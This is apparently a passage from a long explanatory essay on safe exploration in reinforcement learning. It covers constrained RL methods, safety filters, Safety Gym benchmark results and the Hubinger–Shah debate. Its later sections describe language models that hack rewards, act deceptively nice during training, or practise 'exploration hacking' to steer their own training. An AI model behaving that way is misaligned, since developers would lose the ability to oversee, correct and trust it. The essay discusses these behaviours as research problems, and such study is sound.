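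Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describes PID Lagrangian methods, a later refinement that reduces the swings. These methods borrow from the controllers that engineers use in thermostats and cruise control. The ordinary update responds to the accumulated excess of cost over the limit. Adding a response to the current excess damps the swings, and adding one to how fast the cost is rising can prevent an overshoot.

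Even the fully trained delivery robot incurs four times the permitted average cost on a quarter of its trips, and no policy is better under the formalism. If its owner instead limited the average cost of the worst quarter of trips to 1, the robot could take the fast route only once in 16 trips, for an average reward of 6.25. If no trip were allowed any cost, the average reward would be 6. Whether the added safety is worth the lost reward depends on what a unit of cost represents, which could be a worn tyre or an injured pedestrian.

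### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) was an attempt to keep the limit throughout training. Achiam and colleagues described it as the first general-purpose method of its kind to guarantee near-compliance at every round. Instead of nudging a multiplier along from one round to the next, CPO works out a new one from scratch each time, by solving a small optimisation problem:

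$$\max_{\pi} \ E\left[A_r(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{E\left[A_c(s,a)\right]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

Here π_k is the current policy. The advantage A_r is how much more reward an action leads to than the current policy's average choice in the same state, and A_c is the same quantity for cost. The last condition keeps the new policy within a "trust region" around the old one, where D measures how far their action probabilities differ. The algorithm needs this condition because it only has data from states the old policy visits, so its prediction of the new policy's cost is good when the two policies are similar and gets worse as they diverge.

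Achiam and colleagues proved how bad a single update can be. The cost of the new policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, that the new policy's choice of action brings about. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which are ordinary settings, the added term is about 1,400 times ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway. So the bound tells the designer something only if ε is below about 0.07, and a single state in which one action leads to lasting trouble can push it well above that. The theorem is sound, but it is a weak guarantee for a robot that can fall down stairs.

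The working version of CPO also relies on approximations, so a policy sometimes exceeds its cost limit. When that happens, CPO ignores the reward and updates the policy only to reduce the cost. For a margin of safety, Achiam and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the robot was about to enter an unsafe state, and added that predicted risk to the cost.

They tested CPO on a point-like robot, the ant and a simple humanoid. In one task, the robots had to run in a circle without leaving the safe region. In the other, which excluded the humanoid, they had to collect green apples while avoiding red bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, while under the Lagrangian method the cost swung above and below the limit. By 2017, CPO looked like the better algorithm.

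### Overriding single unsafe actions

Both methods change the policy between rounds of training and do not stop a dangerous action as the robot is about to take it. A safety filter does, by checking every action the policy proposes and replacing the unsafe ones. The blocker that Prakash and colleagues tried on the island was a learned safety filter.

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) worked out what an ideal filter would achieve. They start from the largest set of states in which the agent can avoid failure indefinitely, whatever the environment does. This set is close to the complement of the "supercritical" states that Hans and colleagues defined in 2008. A perfect filter intervenes if and only if the proposed action could take the agent out of the set. It would block only the step to the left on the ledge, and it would stop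 the turbine's fuel increases well before the humming became heavy.

With such a filter, any learning algorithm is safe from the first step, however bad its policy. Oh and colleagues also proved that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems still converges when trained with the filter. The best policy it can find this way, run with the same filter, gets as much reward as the best safe policy overall. This answers a common worry that filters interfere with learning, for example because a policy that doesn't account for the filter keeps proposing the same forbidden action and the robot jitters back and forth.

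The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every episode starts inside the safe set. The first assumption is a large one, because whoever builds the filter has to know which actions lead to disaster, and a trial-and-error learner explores because it lacks that kind of knowledge. The theorem separates learning to be safe from learning the task and doesn't show how to do the first.

Some researchers try to manage with an imperfect filter. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) compares a shield that has perfect information with a method that plans ahead and sets its own cautious safety boundaries. Over ten random seeds, the cautious method had no violations during training and ended with a higher reward than the shield, though it cut many early attempts short to do so. The paper's explanation is that a smaller space is quicker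 to explore. This is plausible, but it would not help where the good policies lie close to the danger.

### Robots, tasks and hazards in Safety Gym

When Safety Gym came out in November 2019, researchers had been testing constrained algorithms in different environments with different scoring, which made the algorithms hard to compare. Ray and colleagues offered a common set of environments, built in a physics simulator, with three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and has to coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must learn to walk before it can do anything else.

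Each robot has three possible tasks, each with three levels. Level 0 has nothing unsafe in it.

| Task | What earns reward | What has a cost at level 1 | What level 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a series of target circles | Entering danger zones on the floor | More zones, and fragile vases |
| Button | Pressing whichever button is lit | Danger zones, moving "gremlins", wrong buttons | More zones and gremlins |
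| Push | Pushing a box into a target circle | Danger zones | More zones, and fixed pillars |

Safety Gym has 18 constrained environments, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two levels. Another nine, at level 0, are used to check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot has to learn to avoid hazards in general rather than memorise a safe path.

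The environments are forgiving in other ways. Each of the robot's distance sensors detects only one kind of object, so the robot never has to work out whether an object is a vase or a button. The danger zones are painted circles that don't hurt the robot or end the episode. The level 1 Goal environments also contain one vase that the robot can hit without penalty. This resembles the 2016 example of the office-cleaning robot, whose designer forgot to penalize breaking a vase.

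### The 2019 results

For every training run, Ray and colleagues recorded the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, their per-step measure of safety regret. They ranked any agent that exceeded the cost limit below any agent that stayed within it.

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard RL methods that restrict how much the policy changes in each update, and here they were trained on reward alone. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add the adjustable multiplier. The fifth was CPO. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, the cost limit was 25 per episode, and each combination of algorithm and environment ran with three random seeds. To average over environments, they divided each score by that of unconstrained PPO in the same environment. "Violation" in the table is the average cost above the limit at the end of training, on the same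 scale.

| Algorithm, 18 environments | Return | Cost rate | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |

If unconstrained PPO ended with a cost of 125 per episode, 100 over the limit, a violation of 0.026 would mean a cost of about 28 and a violation of 0.593 a cost of about 84. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward, while CPO kept most of the reward but far exceeded the limit. Both Lagrangian methods also had roughly a quarter of PPO's cost rate, so they reduced unsafe behaviour over the whole of training.

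This reversed the 2017 result, and OpenAI called it surprising. It is fairly credible, since Achiam had led the work on CPO and was now reporting that it did badly. He and his colleagues blamed approximation errors, which the easier tasks of 2017 had not exposed. The test still put CPO at a slight disadvantage, because it left out the model that predicts unsafe states, which in 2017 had made up for nearly all of CPO's approximation errors. Ray and colleagues also tuned the settings by hand, and they warned against reading the results as the best each method can do.

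The averages hide large differences between robots and levels. Each cell below gives the return, with the violation in brackets.

| Algorithm | Point | Car | Doggo | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 (0.054) | 0.373 (0.004) | 0.0 (0.021) | 0.354 (0.034) | 0.126 (0.019) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 (0.014) | 0.374 (0.022) | 0.054 (0.019) | 0.509 (0.024) | 0.153 (0.013) |
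| CPO | 1.005 (0.353) | 0.794 (0.361) | 0.552 (1.065) | 0.946 (0.757) | 0.621 (0.428) |

On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian kept close to the cost limit but earned no reward. Unconstrained PPO had learned to walk and do the tasks with the same body, so the body wasn't what prevented learning. One likely reason is that a robot still learning to walk blunders into hazards, which raises the multiplier until the penalty for any movement exceeds the reward. Ray and colleagues said only that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe locomotion. CPO did learn to move Doggo, but it exceeded the cost limit by more than unconstrained PPO did.

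TRPO-Lagrangian's result on Point is the best evidence for the formalism. It earned more than half of PPO's reward with almost no constraint violation. Both Lagrangian methods did much worse with added hazards. At level 2, one earned about an eighth of the unconstrained reward and the other about a seventh.

### What a compliant training run allows

A limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps works out at a cost rate of 0.025, or one unsafe step in 40. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps. A run that met the limit on average throughout training could therefore contain

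$$0.025 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 250{,}000$$

unsafe steps. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, which raises the allowance to 2.5 million.

The total counts steps, not accidents. A robot that takes 25 steps to cross a danger zone uses up its allowance for the episode in one crossing, so the same total could mean 10,000 crossings, one per episode. These crossings aren't comparable to the roughly 100 drownings on the island, because each drowning destroyed a robot, while here the robot keeps driving. But the cost function doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of harm, and 10,000 crossings of something truly dangerous would be a great many. The formalism doesn't require a limit of 25, and Ray and colleagues treated the limit as the system designer's choice.

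A lower limit would not solve the problem for the kind of algorithm Ray and colleagues tested. These algorithms are model-free, so they don't learn to predict what the environment will do next, and they discard their experience after each update. The researchers conceded that such methods "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". Once a robot has stopped hitting vases, its recent data contain no collisions, so the algorithm has no evidence that it should avoid them. The policy can then drift until the robot hits a vase again. The researchers thought that algorithms with a memory of past experience, or with a learned model of the environment, were more promising.

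OpenAI's announcement had raised the hope of a car that could learn to avoid accidents without having any. Safety Gym's makers said the algorithms released with it could not do this. Ray and colleagues also argued, against critics who think constraints don't help with alignment, that cost functions could be learned from human data, but they did not test this.

In 2021, Achiam wrote that Safety Gym is useful for checking whether a learning procedure is well designed, but not for judging whether a system is safe to deploy, because its hazards are only crude versions of those in robotics. He added that even the best constrained algorithm wouldn't make a question-answering system give correct medical advice if nobody had first collected correct medical data to test it on.

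### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly use Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym that a separate team released in 2023 with more environments and a library of algorithms. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the progression from the gridworlds through Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium, but recommends a different suite, Safe-Control-Gym, as the most suitable.

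*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the old limit of 25 in its tests on the Goal and Button tasks, with 1,000 steps per episode. Two of the competing algorithms earned more reward than the proposed method but never found a policy that complied with the limit. The proposed method did better at staying within the limit, but with the setting chosen for these tests, its policy still broke the constraint often.

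Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a limit on average cost makes sense for battery use or wear and tear, but that no positive limit is acceptable where any cost means a catastrophe. They set the limit to zero and compared their own algorithm with ten others on seven tasks, over 20 million steps and five seeds. They also reported the share of episodes with no violation, which the 2019 tables lack. The table below shows results for seven of the eleven algorithms on the level 2 Goal task with the Point robot.

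| Algorithm | Episodes without a violation | Reward | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 | 42 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.11 | 17 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.5 | 8.7 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 | 88 |
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 | 110 |

The safest algorithm, C-TRPO, still had a violation in about one episode in eight, and its reward was negative. The task rewards the robot for approaching the goal and penalizes it for moving away, so a robot that stood still would have scored higher. SB-TRPO earned a positive reward but exceeded the limit of zero in almost a third of episodes. Results were much better on easier tasks. On a simulated hopping robot with a speed limit, SB-TRPO and CPO both earned good rewards with essentially no violations.

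Some of the failures follow from the methods. When the cost limit is zero, cost can never fall below it, so the Lagrangian update can raise the multiplier but never lower it. The robot is unsafe while the multiplier is too low, but the update can't correct a multiplier that gets too high. CPO spends much of its time over the limit, taking steps that only reduce cost, and Wagner and colleagues found that these steps mostly had no effect on the reward or reduced it. Their own algorithm requires only part of the possible cost reduction from each update, which leaves room to increase the reward.

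They also reran the ten competing algorithms with a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the robots used up the extra allowance and became less safe, but their rewards hardly improved. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety clearly declined. This supports the complaint that a limit is often just a setting that researchers tune, though it doesn't show that a carefully chosen limit would be useless.

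Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in simulation, where violations do no harm, and declare safe exploration, the original question, beyond their scope. If the SB-TRPO robot in the table had kept to its final average of 18 unsafe steps per 1,000 throughout training, it would have taken about 360,000 unsafe steps in 20 million, and early training is usually worse. The benchmark was built to measure safety during learning, but researchers now often use it to measure the safety of the finished policy.

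A 2026 paper, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also departs from the average-cost formalism. It treats violations as a threat to the agent's survival at each step. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, its two algorithms had far fewer violations than an unconstrained method while earning competitive rewards. The benchmark is built around total cost over an episode, so the comparison required some adaptation. Having fewer violations than a method that ignores cost is also an easy test, which the Lagrangian algorithms had already passed in 2019.

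The strongest result on safety during training comes from filtering. Oh and colleagues report no violations while their agents learned on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with final rewards equal to or higher than those of agents without a filter. This is a large improvement over an allowance of 250,000 unsafe steps. However, the method depends on a filter that already identifies dangerous actions, which is much easier to build for hazards marked as circles in a simulator than for a factory floor with people on it.

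## The argument that avoiding mistakes while learning is a capability

When a robot learns to cross a room without touching the hazards, one can reasonably ask whether it has become safer or just more skilled. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, took up the question in his essay "Exploring safe exploration" in January 2020, less than two months after Safety Gym came out. The essay grew out of an exchange with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, who had told him that safe exploration in machine learning usually means that the agent doesn't make a mistake, even by accident. Hubinger thought this definition made little sense, and he argued in part that avoiding accidental mistakes is "just a capabilities problem". This is a blunt statement of the sceptical view, but the claim is narrower than it sounds, and Hubinger was not sceptical of the research itself.

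### Who decides what counts as an accident

Hubinger's argument depends on what "accident" means. Whether a failure counts as an accident varies with whose standpoint one takes, and he considered three.

To the engineer who built a system, an accident is any failure she didn't intend. Hubinger thought this definition was clear enough but far too broad. If safe exploration means preventing accidents in this sense, it covers most of what AI safety researchers worry about, including an agent that disables its own off switch because someone wrote a careless reward function.

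One could instead define an accident as a failure that scores very badly on the loss function, the formula used to grade the model during training. In RL, that means a very low reward. But a model that does badly in an unfamiliar situation has failed to generalise, which is a problem in every branch of machine learning, so safe exploration would just be another name for that problem.

The remaining standpoint is that of the model itself, from which an accident is something the model did not intend or would not endorse afterwards. This definition only works for a model that has intentions. Hubinger had in mind a mesa-optimiser, his term for a trained model that itself pursues a goal, which may differ from the goal its training rewarded. He found this the most sensible of the readings. Under it, avoiding accidents is a capability, because a model that rarely fails by the standard of its own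 goals is good at achieving them, and the purpose of capability research is to produce such models. Having fewer of these accidents does not make the model safer for people if its goals are harmful.

Hubinger applied the phrase "just a capabilities problem" only to mistakes in this last sense, not to existing work on safe exploration. He said that work is useful but that "avoiding accidental mistakes" describes it badly, and he looked for a better description.

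### Exploration within an episode and across episodes

He built the argument on a distinction that Shah had drawn in their earlier exchange. In within-episode exploration, a trained agent acts to find out which situation it is in. A driver who taps the brakes on a wet road is exploring in this sense, and can use the information on the same trip. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. Its designers had randomly varied the game's settings during training, so the system learned to go and check how much health a certain monster had in the current match.

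Across-episode exploration takes place over many training attempts and benefits later ones. Someone who drives into a barrier to see what happens may learn a lot for future trips, but ends the current one. Ordinary RL training reinforces behavior that increases reward within the episode, so it encourages exploration that helps on the same trip, such as tapping the brakes, and discourages hitting the barrier. Designers who want across-episode exploration have to add it. Epsilon-greedy does this with random moves. Random network distillation, a more elaborate method, gives the agent a bonus for reaching states in which it can't yet predict the output of a fixed, randomly generated neural network. These tend to be states it has seldom seen. The method set a record on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to explore a great deal before scoring any points.

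Anything designers add to improve later episodes can hurt performance in the current one. Hubinger saw this as the central problem of safe exploration research and proposed defining the field as improving across-episode exploration. The problem matters most in online learning, where a system keeps learning while in use, because exploration can then mean crashing a real car to gather data.

Shah asked Hubinger for a situation that would count as harmful across-episode exploration but not as an accidental mistake, or the reverse. Hubinger declined to give one because he doubted that "accidental mistake" had a definite meaning. But examples are easy to find. A robot that spends an hour exploring an empty corridor loses reward without having an accident. The reverse case is the vase in Safety Gym that neither the reward nor the constraint penalises. If the vase were real, an engineer would call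 hitting it an accident. So the two definitions differ where the designer's scoring is incomplete, and there Hubinger's is the worse guide to harm, because he measured the damage done by exploration using the actual reward function.

### Shah's defence of the engineer's standpoint

Shah first replied that Hubinger had misread him. He had been reporting how machine-learning researchers use the term, not recommending their definition, and he wanted alignment researchers not to give an established term a second meaning. Hubinger corrected the essay accordingly.

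Shah agreed that the definition doesn't suit powerful AI systems, because it depends on an engineer who judges from outside the whole system. Presumably she can list the mistakes a car might make, but not those of a system whose actions she no longer understands. He thought the definition suits present systems well. A company that wants to train a self-driving car without a single collision knows what a collision is and can use that knowledge to guide the training. Shah cited four papers that do this, including work on shielding and on people who step in to block bad actions. He added that neither those algorithms nor the ones in Safety Gym could reasonably be said to improve exploration from the agent's point of view rather than the engineer's.

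Shah's argument is stronger in this part of the exchange. Hubinger rejected the engineer's standpoint because it covers too much, but safe exploration researchers had never applied it that broadly. They count only harm that happens during learning, and only kinds of harm that somebody has specified beforehand with a label, a limit or a cost. In the island example, that means a robot in the water, which is much narrower than most of AI safety. The model's standpoint, on which the capability argument depends, barely applies to these systems. The policies trained in Safety Gym were not pursuing goals of their own, as Shah pointed out, so they had no inner standpoint from which to make a mistake.

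Shah also suspected that he and Hubinger were discussing two different problems. The first, which the benchmarks address, is to keep an agent from causing harm by mistake while it learns. The second is to keep an agent with a goal of its own from deceiving or hurting people as it explores. Shah thought the two were nearly unrelated and should not share a name. Hubinger had no strong feelings about the name, but he wanted people to work on the second problem as well. Much of the dispute over whether safe exploration is alignment research disappears once it is clear which problem the speaker means.

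They also disagreed about random exploration. Hubinger had called epsilon-greedy fairly easy to make safe, at least on average. He argued that if the policy is safe without the random moves, the environment only has to be safe on average too, and he regarded that as ordinary engineering. Shah replied that an agent that moves at random can still fall into traps. The robot on the ledge is an extreme case. Hubinger's condition is correct, but it leaves all the work of making random moves safe to whoever designs the environment.

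### Whether learning faster means crashing less

Alex Ray, first author on the Safety Gym paper, tentatively predicted that the boundary between episodes would eventually disappear. If future agents learn throughout their lives without being reset, as people do, exploration within episodes and exploration across them become the same thing, which Ray was happy to call safe exploration. Hubinger conceded that he had relied too heavily on the distinction between the two. Shah kept a version of it that doesn't depend on episodes, which separates exploration that the training process itself rewards from exploration that designers have to add a separate incentive for.

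Ray's second point bears more directly on capability. He expected the sharp line between accidents and other behavior to give way to a continuous range from things people want to things they don't. For example, a robot arm that moves in a way that wears out its joints hasn't had an accident, as it would if it crashed into a table, but its owner would still like it to stop. Ray saw the aim of safe exploration as learning such preferences from as little experience as possible. He repeated a joke that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. He concluded that, for now, gains in learning efficiency are probably gains in safe exploration too, though designers might later have to choose between learning safety quickly and learning other things quickly.

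The island experiments by Prakash and colleagues support his argument, since their hybrid agent drowned less often than the standard method and learned the task better. But even the most efficient learner needs one crash if it learns only from crashes. Avoiding that first crash takes knowledge from another source, such as a warning signal or a person, which faster learning doesn't supply.

Another commenter wanted to reduce the problem further. In learning theory, regret is the reward an agent misses by not having followed the best policy from the start. Over N episodes it is

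$$\text{Regret}(N) = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(V^{*} - V_k\right),$$

where V* is the reward per episode of the best policy and V_k is what the agent actually earned in episode k. If a catastrophe would dominate the total, an agent with low regret has to avoid it while still gathering information that helps later. The commenter inferred that safe exploration has the same goal as learning in general, namely low regret, and that some environments merely happen to require caution.

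This argument would make safe exploration a part of capabilities research. One participant in the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* claims that an RL algorithm is reasonable only if its regret, averaged over a natural range of possible worlds, goes to zero in the long run. If every competent learner has low regret, then exploring safely is just learning competently in a dangerous environment.

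But the reduction only goes through if the reward contains every harm at the right price, and even then the resulting caution is of a particular kind. Suppose a delivery robot has 1,000 trips ahead of it and finds a staircase that might be a short cut. There is an even chance that the stairs are passable and save 1 unit of reward on every trip. Otherwise the robot falls, does damage worth K, and a replacement goes back to the old route. Trying the stairs once is worth

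$$0.5 \times 1{,}000 - 0.5 \times K,$$

which is positive whenever K is below 1,000. With 10,000 trips ahead, the robot should risk any damage below 10,000. The more it stands to gain from knowing, the more harm it should be willing to do to find out. And if K covers the repair of the robot but not the person at the bottom of the stairs, an agent with perfectly low regret may well land on that person. Low regret is a good definition of learning well. Whether it is also a definition of learning safely depends on what somebody put into the reward.

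### Exploring goals as well as abilities

Hubinger himself worried about a problem that counting crashes would not detect. An agent that explores to pursue its goal better will look for information about how to reach that goal, but it has no reason to look for evidence that the goal is the wrong one. He called the first kind of search capability exploration and the second objective exploration, and he thought training produces the first by default.

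Hubinger gave the example of an agent that learns in small mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit. It gets the same reward whether it has learned to seek exits or green arrows. In a larger maze where the arrow and the exit are in different places, an agent that seeks arrows will explore capably and find the arrow. It won't try both places to see which one its designers intended. Its exploration makes it better at navigating but doesn't change its goal, a combination he considered the most worrying.

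Adding exploration in the small mazes doesn't help, because the arrow and the exit are in the same place in all of them. Even a mixed training set may not be enough. If the arrow is away from the exit in one maze in a hundred, an arrow-seeking agent gets no reward in that maze, but it learns what it should have done only if something makes it try the exit. Across-episode exploration can do this, so in this case the designers want more of it.

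Shah replied that an agent uncertain about its objective would explore to learn what it was. The agent could estimate the value of that information as it would for anything else it was uncertain about. Hubinger agreed in principle but doubted that anyone knew how to train such an agent, how to verify that they had one, or which range of possible objectives it should consider. Shah had granted that the agent could not do this kind of exploration properly without a well-specified range.

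*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), from the same weeks, partly addresses Hubinger's problem. It describes a method for an agent that doesn't know at first which states are unsafe. Instead of visiting them, the agent shows a person hypothetical behaviours and learns from the feedback. It chooses some of these behaviours because it is very uncertain how much reward they deserve, and a commenter asked Hubinger whether this was already objective exploration. It comes close, because the method looks for errors in the agent's picture of what people want without the agent having to act on them. It doesn't deal with the whole problem, because a policy trained on a good reward could still learn to seek green arrows.

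### Three agents under two definitions

Alignment in the narrow sense concerns what a system is trying to do, and in the broad sense how it behaves. Three kinds of agent discussed in this exchange fare quite differently under these two senses.

A home robot carrying tea to its owner meets a wet floor for the first time, falls and scalds the owner. If the robot is sophisticated enough to be trying to do anything, it is aligned in the narrow sense, because it was trying to do what its owner wanted. It is misaligned in the broad sense, because its owner did not intend the result. Better balance would fix the problem, so it is fair to say the robot lacks a capability, but the fall is still a safety problem because it hurts the owner.

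The second agent crashes because its designers rewarded it for novelty. Suppose a crash reduces a car's reward by 20 units, but the designers add a bonus of 30 divided by the square root of the number of times that kind of crash has happened. The first crash yields 30 − 20 = 10, the second yields about 21.2 − 20 = 1.2, and the third would lose 2.7. The car therefore maximises its reward by crashing twice in each new way, whether into a wall or into a bus, and then stopping. The final policy may be faultless. If the streets are real, the behaviour is misaligned in the broad sense, and it is also misaligned in the narrow sense because the car is trying to do something its owner does not want. Greater capability would not help, since a more capable learner would find the crashes that increase its reward sooner. In the terms of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, this is a specification problem, because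 the designers are rewarding the wrong thing. In a simulator the same bonus would be harmless, and the crashes would provide useful data.

The arrow-seeking agent is the reverse of the robot with the tea. It does everything its designers intended in the small mazes, so it looks aligned in the broad sense until it meets a maze where the arrow and the exit are in different places. In the narrow sense it was misaligned from the start, even though it had made no mistakes, and a safety benchmark based on cost would give it a perfect score. Greater capability makes the problem worse, because the agent reaches the wrong place faster and in more kinds of maze. Some of the usual remedies could also make it worse, since an agent that keeps to behaviour known to be safe will take longer to reveal its goal.

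Of the three cases, Hubinger's phrase therefore fits only the spilt tea. Most research on safe exploration deals with cases between the tea and the crashes, where the agent lacks skill and its training procedure also pushes it to try dangerous things.

### Measuring the overlap with capability

An improvement can increase both capability and safety, as the earlier example of a car that brakes sooner in the rain suggests. Many sceptics' underlying doubt is whether safety researchers should spend their time on improvements that capability researchers would make anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to settle this kind of question by measurement. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

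They gave each of 26 language models tuned for conversation a capability score. To compute it, they collected the models' results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning and extracted the dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation. Then they ranked the same models on various safety benchmarks, with higher scores meaning safer, and checked how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean that the more capable model was always the safer one. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

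| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI, violations | Commits few ethical violations in text adventure games | −53.0% |
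| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinions back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell by argument whether a safety problem is distinct from capability. To illustrate this, they listed rival verbal arguments for several fields under the heading "dubious". They would presumably have put the exchange between Hubinger and Shah there too.

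A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities can still be relevant to safety, however. Ren and colleagues accepted that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents, the kind of harm that safe exploration addresses, although such systems could also do more damage in the wrong hands. A high correlation suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve, with or without help from safety researchers. The companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, therefore advises people to work on safety problems that scale doesn't solve. This advice, like Christiano's reason for preferring the narrow definition of alignment, is about priorities, and it doesn't settle what the neglected or crowded problems should be called.

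In their calibration results, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across the language models, while the calibration error in the table had a correlation of 20.1%, although both are supposed to measure whether a model's confidence is justified. So whether a safety property counts as a capability depends on the measure and not just on the field. The same is true of the gridworlds' island, where the count of drownings can distinguish a safer learner from a better one but the hidden performance score can't.

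The study covered only language and vision models, and its benchmarks included neither the gridworlds nor Safety Gym. The closest to an RL environment was MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that tests whether an agent seeks power or does harm while pursuing its goals. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about safe exploration, and its results are for models current in 2024.

The 2019 results of Ray and colleagues allow a crude version of the same test. On average, the algorithms rank in the same order for reward as for unsafe behaviour during training, with TRPO highest on both and PPO-Lagrangian lowest. On this evidence, a researcher could not have presented an improvement in reward as progress on safety. The evidence is thin, because it covers only five algorithms, three of which were designed to give up reward for safety. Reward on these tasks is also much narrower than general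 capability. A proper test would be to make one constrained algorithm more powerful and see whether its unsafe behaviour during training decreased.

Still, the contrast with the island makes sense. Drowning ends the episode and loses the robot its reward, so learning to earn more reward includes learning to avoid the water, and safety improves with capability. In Safety Gym, the fastest route to a target may cross a danger zone that doesn't slow the robot down, and a better learner trained only to maximize reward will take it. Greater capability therefore brings safer exploration only when the harm also lowers the agent's score, and many real harms don't because they fall on someone else.

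### Exploring motives in language models

Hubinger's question about goals has come up again with language models, which developers now train with large amounts of RL after the models have learned to imitate text. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (Riché, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, distinguishes action exploration in this training, which concerns what the model does, from motivation exploration, which concerns why the model does it and how it perceives itself while doing it.

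They use "motivations" to mean high-level features inside the network, rather than felt desires. These features influence the network's behaviour and stay partly the same from one task to another, so they characterise the apparent writer of the text more than the situation. The reward does very little to determine them. In a programming task, a clean solution and a hack that merely passes the tests can earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't fully determine even the action. It determines motives even less, because a model that is being nice and one that is being deceptively nice may do exactly the same things throughout training. The same ambiguity arose with the arrow-seeking agent, where it concerned places in a maze rather than motives.

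Riché and colleagues use the distinction to divide up the work. They expect capability researchers to solve action exploration as a by-product of making training efficient. These researchers also have some interest in motives, because a model that drifts between incompatible characters is hard to train and even harder to sell, but they only need to keep the product coherent. They don't need to ask whether its character is good, and constraining its motives might even slow training.

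The division is plausible for motives but a little too generous for actions. Capability researchers want action exploration to find high-reward behaviour quickly and across a wide range. The Safety Gym rankings suggest that an efficient search can still do harm along the way, so counting the search for good actions as capability research doesn't mean the old problem of safe exploration belongs there too.

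Hubinger wanted agents that test whether their goal is the right one, whereas Riché and colleagues want developers to influence which motives are active while training reinforces the model's actions. One such technique is inoculation prompting, which *Kajetan Dymkiewicz's Shortform* describes as pairing training examples that show a bad trait with a prompt that explicitly requests it. This is meant to keep the trait from becoming part of the model's default behaviour. Other options include discarding training attempts in which the model reasons like a cheat, and giving the model a way to report a task that rewards cheating.

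They see one structural advantage in working on motives. If developers block actions that earn high reward, training keeps pushing the model to find a way around the block, such as deceiving the developers. Shaping the motives needn't put any reward out of reach, so that pressure should be weaker.

Some experiments suggest this. Researchers at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in RL environments went on to behave badly in unrelated tests, and that inoculation prompts changed this even though the models behaved the same way in training. Other work found that training a model only on correct results can still make it cheat more if its reasoning dwells on exploits. Riché and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive rather than decisive", which seems right because none of these experiments separates the effects of motives from those of actions.

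Greater capability also makes the problem harder because a model that understands its own training might choose which behaviours to try and so influence what training reinforces, a possibility known as exploration hacking. Hubinger allowed for something similar in a 2020 footnote, suggesting that an agent aware of its training would have reasons of its own to explore across episodes. According to Riché and colleagues, leading reasoning models already meet some of the requirements for exploration hacking.

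Their most serious doubt is whether the techniques would affect the model's motives at all. A model could learn to give a benign account of itself while something else drives its behaviour, much as people find respectable reasons for what they were going to do anyway. A developer who had only this account could not tell whether the model's motives had changed or just its description of them. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* recommends combining experiments on behaviour with efforts to make AI systems more transparent, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network.

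## The argument that constraints only move the alignment problem

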